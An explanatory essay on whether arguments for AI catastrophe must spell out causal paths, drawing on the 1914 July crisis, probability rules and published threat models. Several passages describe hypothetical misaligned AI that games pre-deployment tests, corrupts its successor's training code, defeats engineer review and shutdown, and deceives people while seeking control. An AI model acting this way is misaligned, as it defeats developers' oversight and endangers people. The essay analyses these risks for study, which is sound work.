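# Must arguments for AI catastrophe specify a step-by-step causal path?

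## The demand for a causal path, and what happened in July 1914

Some people argue that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, either by killing every human being or by leaving humanity permanently unable to steer its own future. Many critics hold that nobody should believe in the catastrophe until somebody has described a causal path to it, meaning a sequence of events in which each step helps to bring about the next. Historians have debated a similar question for a century. Some explain the First World War by the particular events of July 1914, others by conditions that they think would have produced a great war anyway.

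In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, the newspaper columnist Neil Steinberg asks, "But how, exactly? What are the specifics?" Steinberg put the question to Google's chatbot Gemini, which listed four categories of risk. Steinberg responded "Again, how?" to a line about a machine that "neutralizes" whatever stands in its way. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks "what is the Hazard, exactly?" and complains that "AI" is too imprecise an answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They report that the title led them to expect a book full of evidence for its claim, but that they did not find one.

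The demand reached a much wider audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Not every critic asked for a mechanism. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball objects mainly to the framing, which Ball says the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

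Some people who expect catastrophe, or at least take it seriously, respond by describing a path. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a very short one, taken from a work of fiction, in which a superintelligent AI exists, it creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. The paper acknowledges that some readers will find the exact route unrealistic. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes a more systematic attempt by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, who sort the ways AI might kill everyone into classes and give example scenarios for each. Such a path gives critics something definite to examine. It also needs support at every step because, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, evidence for one step does not support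 the whole chain.

Others reply with a structural argument, which holds that structural pressures or a lasting imbalance make an outcome likely, without saying which events will produce it. A structural pressure is a lasting condition, such as rivalry or competition, that pushes many actors the same way whatever events occur. AI companies are under such pressure because investors want them to build fast and competitors in the United States and China are building too. The imbalance people usually mean is one of ability. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, but he names no event that would cause this. An extreme version of the argument holds that only a superintelligence could predict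 what a superintelligence would do. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, ranks this version as the vaguest and least probable of five scenarios.

### Possible, likely, preventable

Someone who asks "How exactly?" may want a reason to think catastrophe is possible, a reason to think it is likely, or help in preventing it. People on both sides switch between these requests, and a good answer to one can be a poor answer to another.

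If the doubt is about whether catastrophe is possible, a single path settles it, however improbable, as long as every step could really happen. This standard is still hard to meet for extinction, because people live in many places and circumstances and can adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore require an account of why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. The standfirst to Michael Vermeer's article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* makes the doubt explicit: "A little math tells us it wouldn't be that easy". But extinction could be difficult to cause and still be possible, and failing to find a path is weak evidence that none exists unless the search was thorough.

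Likelihood is another matter. The probability of catastrophe is the probability that any path at all occurs, including those that nobody has thought of, so one vivid story barely moves it. Current estimates hardly deserve the name. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures from 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI) to 99.99% (the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and Hinton says that anyone who offers such numbers is making a wild guess. Benthall suggests a more orderly way to think about it, with risk as a product:

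R = H × E × V

Here H is the probability of the hazard, E the value exposed to it, and V the vulnerability of what is exposed. At most, E is every human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. With an E that large, R is enormous unless H or V is close to zero. The argument therefore depends on H and V, which nobody has measured, so it is fair to ask what H refers to before arguing about its size.

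Prevention seems to require a causal path more than anything else does, since a safeguard has to interrupt some step in it. Some critics use this to argue for calm. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct their argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. Each step is a checkpoint where people could intervene, so they have the means to prevent the disaster. Swoboda and colleagues answer that the checkpoints are weak once the superintelligence exists, because a system far better than humans at planning and persuasion would probably find ways around them.

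The checkpoints argument itself makes a claim about the path to catastrophe, though its users seldom notice this. If catastrophe could happen without the full automation of the economy, guarding that checkpoint achieves little, so a critic who relies on checkpoints needs to explain the path just as much as a believer does.

### What counts as catastrophe

Benthall finds something grimly funny in the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and asks what could be similarly bad. Sienicki and Sienicki give an answer, and their three outcomes are what "catastrophe" means here:

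- Extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible collapse: humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization, though some people may live on.
- Permanent loss of human control, which they call disempowerment: humanity no longer has meaningful influence over its long-term course, nor any realistic way of getting it back. People might remain alive and even prosperous.

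*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) has nearly the same list. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to use "existential risk" only for extinction because, they say, most of the public argument is about it.

The choice of outcome matters because different outcomes require different paths. An argument for extinction has to explain why no community would survive. Loss of control could happen without a disaster, through a long series of decisions to hand things over to AI systems until people no longer had the means to take them back. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts both passive ceding of control and active subversion by AI systems as loss of control, and requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which is a weaker condition than permanence. Refuting every known route to extinction would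 therefore not refute the argument for gradual loss of control.

AI systems in late 2026 can work with considerable autonomy, carry out cyberattacks and speed up AI research. One has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, among the most famous in mathematics. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, but Axios notes that some AI agents have since acted autonomously and maliciously.

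### Why 1914

Nobody can check an argument about AI catastrophe against the outcome, but the outcome of the First World War is known and the evidence is unusually full. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, call it "by far the most studied interstate war in history". They trace the wealth of documents to the Bolsheviks, who published the tsarist regime's secret treaties to discredit it. Other governments then published selected documents from their own archives to show that they were not to blame, which hurt the early debate. Levy and Vasquez also quote the historian Paul Kennedy's warning that the war offers enough data to suit any hypothesis a strategist brings to it.

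After a century of this work, scholars still disagree about whether the war had to happen. Margaret MacMillan (2014), in *Was World War I Inevitable?*, a talk in Sarajevo, said it was illogical and dangerous to believe that war was bound to come, since people who think something is inevitable don't try to prevent it. Other scholars think some great war would have come whatever happened that summer.

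Describing their disagreement requires three terms. A trigger is the event that sets off an outcome when the conditions for it are already present. Historians also call it a catalyst, spark or precipitant. An outcome is contingent if a small, realistic change in earlier events would have prevented it. It is overdetermined if it had more causes than were needed, so that removing one would not have prevented it.

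People often call the war overdetermined when they only mean that it had many causes. Levy and Vasquez point out that the technical meaning is stricter. There must be several sets of conditions, each sufficient (enough on its own to ensure war), so that war would still follow if one set were broken up. A war with ten causes, all of them necessary, is very fragile, because the absence of any one would have prevented it. A war could also be neither contingent nor overdetermined, if it had only one sufficient set of causes but no small change could have disrupted that set.

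The comparison with AI is limited because the powers of 1914 were rivals of broadly similar strength. Their war is a much better test of arguments that catastrophe could come from competition than of arguments that it could come from a vast gap in ability.

### From Sarajevo to the British declaration of war

Europe's great powers belonged to two blocs. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance, though Italy stayed neutral in 1914 and joined the other side a year later. France, Russia and Britain made up the Triple Entente. France and Russia had a military alliance; Britain had settled its colonial quarrels with both but had not promised to fight for either. Serbia, a small Slav kingdom on Austria-Hungary's southern border, belonged to neither bloc and looked to Russia for protection.

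- **28 June.** Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shoots dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and the archduke's wife Sophie in Sarajevo, the capital of Austrian-ruled Bosnia. Serbian army officers had helped to arm the plotters.
- **5–6 July.** Austria-Hungary asks Germany where it stands. Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promise support for whatever Vienna decides to do about Serbia, even if Russia intervenes. Historians call this promise the "blank check".
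- **23 July.** After more than two weeks of internal argument and drafting, Austria-Hungary hands Serbia an ultimatum with ten demands and a limit of 48 hours.
- **25 July.** Serbia accepts most of the demands but refuses to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a criminal inquiry on Serbian soil. Austria-Hungary breaks off relations. Both countries begin to mobilize, which means calling up reservists and moving the army to its war positions.
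- **26–27 July.** Russia starts preparatory military measures. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposes a conference of the four powers not directly involved, and Germany declines.
- **28 July.** Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. Its guns open fire on Belgrade, the Serbian capital, that night.
- **29 July.** Tsar Nicholas II orders the general mobilization of the Russian army, then cancels the order the same evening after a telegram from Wilhelm, his cousin. Russia falls back on a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary.
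- **30 July.** Under pressure from his ministers and generals, Nicholas changes his mind again and approves general mobilization, to begin the next day. Whether this step made a wider war automatic is one of the things historians dispute.
- **31 July.** Germany demands that Russia stop within twelve hours, and asks France whether it would stay neutral. Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization.
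- **1 August.** Russia does not stop. Germany mobilizes and declares war on Russia; France mobilizes the same afternoon.
- **2 August.** German troops occupy Luxembourg. The German war plan calls for defeating France first, by marching around its border fortresses, and Berlin demands free passage through neutral Belgium.
- **3 August.** Belgium refuses. Germany declares war on France.
- **4 August.** German troops invade Belgium. Britain, which had guaranteed Belgian neutrality by a treaty of 1839, demands that they withdraw. The deadline passes at eleven that night, London time, without a German promise to do so, and Britain is at war.

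## Mechanisms, threat models and scenarios: how much of a path an argument can give

Historians can date the steps from Sarajevo to the British declaration of war almost to the hour, because those steps happened and left documents behind. Anyone who argues about a future catastrophe has to choose how much of the path to specify. There are roughly four levels of detail, and critics who ask for "a path" seldom say which they would accept.

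Take the worry that an AI company could lose control of the AI systems that carry out its research.

A bare possibility is the claim that something could happen and nothing we know rules it out. Such a claim is easy to make but barely helps someone who has to decide what to do.

A mechanism explains why one kind of event tends to produce another, and it can do so without identifying a particular company or event. For example, developers train AI systems partly by rewarding work that graders approve of. If the graders can't check the work properly, work that merely looks good also earns the reward, so training may produce a system that behaves well only when somebody can check. The more research a company hands over to AI, the less of it people can check.

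A path with its barriers includes each step and the reason the safeguard at that step fails. In this example the system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Step | Safeguard | Why the safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|
| The company lets the system write the training code for its successor | Tests before the system gets the job | The system recognizes the tests and behaves well in them |
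| The system changes the code so that the successor will share its goals | Engineers review every change | There is too much code to read, so the engineers rely on a copy of the same system |
| The company puts the successor in charge of its computers | Managers can switch the successor off | A rival is close behind, and no manager wants to stop work over a suspicion |
| The successor keeps control when people try to take it back | Governments and other companies step in | They depend on the successor by then, and copies of it run elsewhere |

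A scenario turns this into a story, often with dates. For example, in April 2028 a Californian company, eight weeks behind its main rival, lets its AI system write the training code. In June an engineer finds a change nobody asked for. The release is nine days away, so the engineer's manager puts off the investigation.

A critic can attack any row of the table, for instance by showing that engineers could review enough of the code. The story is easier to picture but harder to argue with. Its dates have no bearing on whether the danger is real, and each one makes the exact story less likely to come true. But the story lets readers judge whether people under pressure would behave like that manager.

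The table is a small threat model, meaning an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what means and past which safeguards. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses the term more loosely for a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms that might lead to catastrophe. A published threat model may therefore describe much less than a full path.

### The case for a mechanism

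The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made the best-known case that an explanation needs at least a mechanism. In *Nuts and Bolts for the Social Sciences* (1989), he argued that explaining an event requires naming its cause and showing, or at least suggesting, how the cause produced it. Without a mechanism, a correlation can be mistaken for a cause. For example, barometers fall before storms, but a drop in air pressure produces both.

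Elster criticized the habit of explaining social facts by who benefits from them. Some Marxists, for example, held that divisions among workers persist because they help capitalists. Elster asked by what steps the benefit could produce the divisions. A capitalist who paid to divide the working class would bear the whole cost but share the gain with every competitor. There may be an answer, but without one the benefit doesn't explain why the divisions persist.

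The claim that competition makes AI companies careless also needs a mechanism. If customers abandon a company whose product misbehaves, competition rewards care. The claim holds for harms that customers can't detect or that fall on other people, and we learn this only by asking how competition would make companies careless. Asking how also exposes steps that cannot happen. For example, a story in which an AI kills everybody next year fails, whatever the AI's goals, if the AI still needs people to run the power stations.

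Other social scientists took up the demand, and Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg collected essays by several of them in *Social Mechanisms* (1998). A standard example in this literature is Robert Merton's account of a bank run, in which a false rumor leads some depositors to withdraw their money, the sight of the queue persuades others to do the same, and a sound bank fails. At every stage, the account describes what people believe, what they do as a result, and how their actions change what others believe.

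Elster concedes in his essay in that volume that mechanisms explain better than they predict. Some children of alcoholics drink heavily and others never touch alcohol. A mechanism can explain either outcome afterwards, but nobody can say beforehand which mechanism will be stronger. Similarly, training that rewards mere appearances is a mechanism by which misalignment could arise, but identifying it doesn't show that misalignment will outpace counteracting forces, such as better tools for checking an AI system's work.

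The demand for a mechanism also faces objections. Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba argued in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994) that it never ends, because every link in a mechanism joins a cause to an effect, and someone can ask for the mechanism behind that link too. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anybody knew how it worked. But doctors had many patients, and repeated trials can show that a cause works even when nobody knows how. Nobody has observed many civilizations building superintelligence, so an argument about AI has to rely on mechanisms far more than medicine does.

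It doesn't follow that the argument needs a full path. Explaining an event requires the path it took, but a prediction can sometimes do without one. *Nuts and Bolts* describes a person with a cancer that is certain to kill within a year who dies in a car crash. The cancer doesn't explain the death, because the crash caused it. Yet a doctor who had predicted death within the year would have been right, and for a good reason. The doctor still knew what the tumor was doing to the body, and an argument for AI catastrophe without a comparable account of the mechanism is a guess.

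### An argument for every arrow

Sienicki and Sienicki ask for more than a mechanism, and set out an illustrative chain of seven stages. A hazardous process involving AI begins, has effects in the real world, spreads widely, withstands attempts to stop it, and grows into a catastrophe for civilization; then preservation and recovery fail, and the outcome becomes permanent. They allow stages to coincide and a path to join the chain partway along, but they require a separate argument, from evidence or theory, for each step from one stage to the next.

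Their strictness matters most near the end of the chain, because even an unprecedented global disaster would probably leave survivors. A short formula, in simplified notation, shows how much this leaves open:

P(X) = P(D) × (1 − Q) + P(X without D)

X is any of the three permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of human control). D is an AI-related disaster on the scale of civilization, and Q is the probability of avoiding all three permanent outcomes once D has happened. Suppose, for illustration, that D has a probability of 20%. The probability of reaching X through D is then 0.2% if Q is 99%, and 10% if Q is 50%. Proof that AI could black out half the world would help us estimate the probability of D, but not Q.

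The last term covers permanent outcomes that involve no such disaster, above all a gradual loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki would drop it only if someone explicitly assumed that its probability is zero. This route needs its own arguments too. Delegation alone doesn't establish a permanent loss of control, because people may keep the power to reverse it.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a standard for judging paths. They assign no probabilities and deliberately leave out methods of causing harm. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin tries to lay out the paths themselves for six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. For each risk, Chin names a hazard, an event that releases it and a consequence, then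 draws a flowchart of one example.

The flowcharts are useful because they show where a safeguard could go, which a bare warning about disempowerment would not. With weapons, a developer can limit what the model is able to do. With gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that does many jobs well, which is what most people want from it. Chin concludes that most of the protection has to come later, in how society adopts AI and in whether people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

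By the standard of Sienicki and Sienicki, though, several arrows have little support. Chin's short path for sudden loss of control, with the bioweapons and drones, does not explain why nobody survives. In the geopolitical path, the hazard is a destabilized world and the consequence is war, but where the path should name an event, Chin writes that it "could be triggered by any event". Even a paper devoted to causal paths relies on a structural argument at that point, much as some historians do about 1914. Chin acknowledges that the paper gives only one scenario for each risk, does not claim to cover the likely alternatives, and assigns no probabilities.

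### What RAND tested

RAND, an American research organization that works on national security, took the opposite approach in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its researchers chose particular routes to extinction and asked whether an AI could complete them. Vermeer, the study's first author, regarded pandemics and nuclear war as much more tangible dangers than AI, but the team set its skepticism aside and assumed an AI was trying to kill everyone.

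The study looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, it found that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to cause, that nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause it, and that pandemics were a bigger threat. The obstacle is nearly always that some people would survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and an AI would then have to find them. Ordinary warming would leave habitable land near the poles. The researchers were less confident that people would survive the deliberate release of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, which might leave no habitable land.

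They also found that such an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, get help from people while hiding its purpose, and keep running after the people who maintain it were gone. These requirements are the most useful part of the study, because governments and companies can watch for each of them. Extinction by these routes would take sustained effort, so the study gives little support to fears that an AI might kill everyone by accident.

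The study couldn't show that extinction was impossible, and the researchers didn't claim that it did. It covered only three routes to extinction, which is a small sample. Finding that one nuclear war would leave survivors also doesn't settle what would happen if a pandemic followed.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* raises a different objection: an AI need not hurry once people have permanently lost control, and historical genocides show how much killing is possible with simple technology once one side has control. This is a fair point against any calculation in which survivors of the first attack regroup and fight back. But it assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is the step most in need of an argument. RAND's results provide little evidence about that step in either direction, because they concern whether a weapon could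 kill everyone, and an AI might take control without using one.

### Stories with dates

Chin's path for sudden loss of control draws on a work of fiction, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario that gives dates for its events. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research while racing a Chinese rival. In one ending, the race continues and misaligned systems eventually kill humanity. In the other, people slow down in time to prevent this.

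AI 2027 claims less for its scenario than many readers assumed. It presents the scenario as a best guess and aims for predictive accuracy, but it also calls the job "an impossible task", comparable to predicting the course of a third world war. Its writers worked through one period at a time, threw the whole draft away and started again, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. When they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and their median dates were somewhat later.

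*AI 2027* defends its level of detail for two reasons. Writing out the whole picture makes a forecaster notice questions that a general argument skips, and concrete predictions let everyone check later who was right. The second reason sets it apart from most writing on the subject, and its authors have followed through on it.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% on a test of fixing real software bugs by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario's leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, whereas the real American leaders were at most about two months apart.

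In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. They also recorded a miss on the scenario's prediction that in mid-2026 the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and put enormous effort into acquiring computing power. As far as the AI Futures Project could tell, nothing like this had happened, although the gap between the best Chinese and American models was about as large as in the scenario.

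The timing error then reversed, and the scenario began to look too slow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. They based this on an estimate of the company's current rate of progress by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Three months earlier, all of their models had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

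This is a respectable record for a story about the near future, even considering that its authors graded it. It supports the scenario's main mechanism, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, much more than it supports either ending. Both endings share the same early chapters, so getting 2025 and 2026 roughly right isn't evidence for one over the other. The steps that lead to people's deaths in the story, from a hidden misaligned goal to the release of a weapon, all come after the part we can check so far.

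The authors use the score to adjust their timeline, lengthening it when events run slow and shortening it when they run fast. This is a sensible way to update a forecast, but it means that being early or late will hardly ever count against the story. Errors about what happens rather than when, like the one about China, are a better test.

Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but only as an illustration of how things might go. A company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable, which escapes its makers' control, gains money and human helpers, and spreads a disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. Humanity eventually goes extinct. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this story, because they think the endpoint is easier to predict than the route. Readers can't test such a story by checking whether its events happen on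 schedule. If Sable's disease turned out to be biologically impossible, they would say that a superintelligence would find another method.

Readers who find the details absurd may still reject the conclusion along with them. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, describes this reaction to an earlier sketch of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI orders proteins by email and uses them to build microscopic machines. Yudkowsky meant the sketch as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, but many readers thought they had to believe that particular scenario and considered the argument no further.

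### Assuming a future and arguing from there

The same essay tries a remedy. It assumes that a general AI exists, that safety research has failed and that somebody has given the AI the goal of making Earth uninhabitable. It also assumes that the AI has no advanced nanotechnology, can't keep redesigning itself into something far better, and manipulates people no better than a skilled con artist. The essay argues that speed, memory and better planning would still make the AI dangerous enough. Few people would call the whole set of assumptions likely, but they are meant to separate the question of whether such an AI could win a contest with humanity from arguments about whether anyone will build it or what it would want.

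Bales calls a threat model of this kind conditional. An ordinary threat model has to defend its picture of the future, while a conditional one assumes the picture and asks how likely catastrophe would be if it were correct. The arithmetic is simple. If A stands for the assumptions, then

P(X) = P(A) × P(X if A) + P(not A) × P(X if not A)

A conditional model estimates only P(X if A), the probability of catastrophe if its assumptions hold. Suppose a reader gives the assumptions a 30% chance and accepts the model's estimate that catastrophe would then have a 10% chance. The reader should put the overall risk at 3% or more, because catastrophe might also happen if the assumptions are false. Showing that the assumptions are doubtful lowers P(A), which is worth doing, but it doesn't challenge the model's reasoning about what would happen if they were true.

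Bales's model assumes a future without the features skeptics most often object to. No single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI seeks unlimited power. But AI does become much more capable and spreads through the economy. Bales argues that AI would then cause several harms at once, which would make one another worse and together could lead to a permanent catastrophe.

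The mechanism behind the middle claim is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that reduces a government's capacity. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong. A run of cyberattacks can use up people and money needed elsewhere, as Covid did in Britain, where the health system had little spare capacity at the pandemic's peak. In a society weakened this way, a few people could gain power permanently, or people could hand so many decisions to AI that nobody was directing the society. An AI would also need less capability and less desire for power to take over such a society than to take over a healthy one.

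Bales concentrates on what could go wrong and mostly leaves out how AI might strengthen a society's defenses. This suits the stated aim of showing that the danger is plausible enough to study. Bales compares the exercise to NASA's practice of examining how a mission might fail without predicting that it will. Inferring the probability of catastrophe from this exercise would be a mistake.

Conditional models can also go out of date. Bales finished this one in February 2025 and assumed that people could keep up with the pace of change over the coming decades. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, that assumption may hold for only a year or two. Bales allows for this, and replies that it may be important to get through even a short period well.

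## How added detail changes the probability of a claim

Adding an event to a story can make it more convincing, but never more likely to come true. Compare two predictions. In one, an AI system seizes control of the company that built it before 2030. In the other, the same thing happens after a manager ignores a warning. Any future that fits the second prediction also fits the first, and some futures fit only the first. This is the conjunction rule:

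P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Multiplication gives the exact figure:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A)

The last term is the probability of B if A has happened. In a longer story, the probability of each step is calculated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a path to catastrophe has six steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole path then has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so it probably won't happen even though each step is likely.

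Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this multiplication doesn't require the steps to be independent. Two events are independent if the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Independence matters only if we drop the "if A" and multiply the probabilities that each step would have on its own.

The 26% belongs to one path, and catastrophe might come by another. When several routes are independent, the quickest way to combine them is to work out the chance that none of them occurs and subtract it from one:

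P(at least one route) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here n is the number of routes and p is the probability of each. With five routes at 10% each, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Some historians rely on the same rule when they think that a later crisis would have brought a great war even if July 1914 had passed peacefully.

### What the routes have in common

Five routes at 10% each give 41% only if they are independent. Other relations between them give very different totals:

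| How the five routes are related | Chance that at least one occurs |
|---|---|
| No two of them can happen together | 50% |
| They are independent | 41% |
| All of them need one condition that has a 20% chance | 19% |
| They always happen together | 10% |

In the third row, the shared condition might be an AI system that wants control and can hide this from its developers. There is a 20% chance that such a system exists, and each route has a 50% chance if it does, so each still has a 10% chance overall. But the total is now 20% × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19%. Adding another fifty routes that need the same condition could not raise the total above 20%.

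A safeguard that covers every route has a similar effect. If the five routes are independent, but an off switch would stop any of them and works four times out of five, the 41% falls to about 8%. This assumes the switch is as reliable in a crisis as at any other time. If the systems most likely to cause harm are also the best at disabling switches, the figure is higher.

Making one route less likely can also make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the best AI models to governments and trusted companies, which may reduce some dangers but makes it easier for a few people to gain too much power. Suppose such a measure halves the probability of one 10% route and doubles that of another. The combined probability of the five routes rises from 41% to about 45%, even though the measure reduced the risk it was meant to reduce.

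### Why a detailed story seems likelier

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a complete suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The forecasters therefore judged the more detailed story to be over three times as likely, which violates the conjunction rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

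The same 1983 study by Tversky and Kahneman found a smaller effect for a 30% fall in American oil consumption. Forecasters gave the fall a probability of 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

No individual forecaster broke the rule, because each saw only one version of a question. The invasion may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first group had overlooked, in which case the mistake was the first group's low estimate. The same two explanations are possible when a story about an AI with a bioweapon alarms a reader. The vivid detail may have misled the reader, or the story may have corrected an estimate that was low only because the reader couldn't think of any way for catastrophe to happen. The reader can check by estimating the probability of the story and the probability of catastrophe in general. If the reader learned something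 from the story, the estimate for catastrophe in general should also have risen, and it should be at least as high as the estimate for the story.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from how likely the cause is to produce the effect. An invasion of Poland would quite probably have led to a diplomatic rupture, and this high conditional probability raised people's estimates of the probability that both would happen, although the invasion itself was unlikely. People may make the same error about AI if they agree that an AI in control of the world's weapons could kill everyone, but forget to consider how likely an AI is to gain that control.

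Their study also found that students made this error less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. When 147 students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. The error rate dropped to 25% among students asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% among those who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Readers of an AI scenario can do something similar by imagining 100 futures and counting how many are left after each step.

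Yudkowsky used this research early on. *Burdensome Details*, his essay about the Istanbul result, warns that futurists could make unsupported predictions persuasive by bundling them into a detailed history. He therefore knew about the conjunction rule when he later objected to multiplying probabilities, as described below.

### Splitting an outcome into cases

People also raise their estimates when somebody divides an outcome into cases. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with what they called support theory. On their account, people judge a description of an event, and the judgment depends on how much evidence the description brings to mind:

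P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s is the support a person finds for each description. Breaking A into named cases brings more evidence to mind, so s(A) rises although the event is the same. In one experiment, Stanford students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States came from natural causes. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%. Listing unnatural causes separately raised those estimates from 32% to 53%, so the total for all deaths was 126%.

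A person who lists ten ways for AI to cause a catastrophe will tend to arrive at a higher total probability than a person who considers "catastrophe" as a whole. The same bias tends to make safety seem more likely to someone who lists ten ways for humanity to come through safely.

*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) looked for this effect in experts' judgments about the past. In one experiment, experts went date by date through the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They judged how likely a peaceful ending had become and, separately, how likely the more violent endings still were. For some of the experts, the researchers had divided the violent endings into cases, for example by whether the fighting stayed local and whether anybody used nuclear weapons.

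Dividing the possible endings made violence seem more likely, and it made the experts slower to conclude that violence was no longer possible. It also made their probabilities inconsistent. A crisis ends either peacefully or violently, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%, but those of experts who had thought hard about the alternatives tended to add up to more.

Tetlock and Lebow also found that experts who were committed to general laws of politics and liked questions to be settled were more likely to deny that history had nearly gone another way. So an expert can underestimate how easily history could have gone differently by never imagining the alternatives, or overestimate it by imagining them in detail.

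This can mislead both sides of the debate about 1914. A historian who lists the ways the July crisis could have ended peacefully will tend to find the war contingent, while one who lists the later crises that could have started a war will tend to find it overdetermined. Both lists may be accurate, but their length doesn't show how probable war was. A better method is to divide war and peace into equally detailed cases and make their probabilities add up to 100%.

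### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the multiplication rule to AI. Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, considered systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith then gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming in each case that the earlier ones were true:

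| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
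| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

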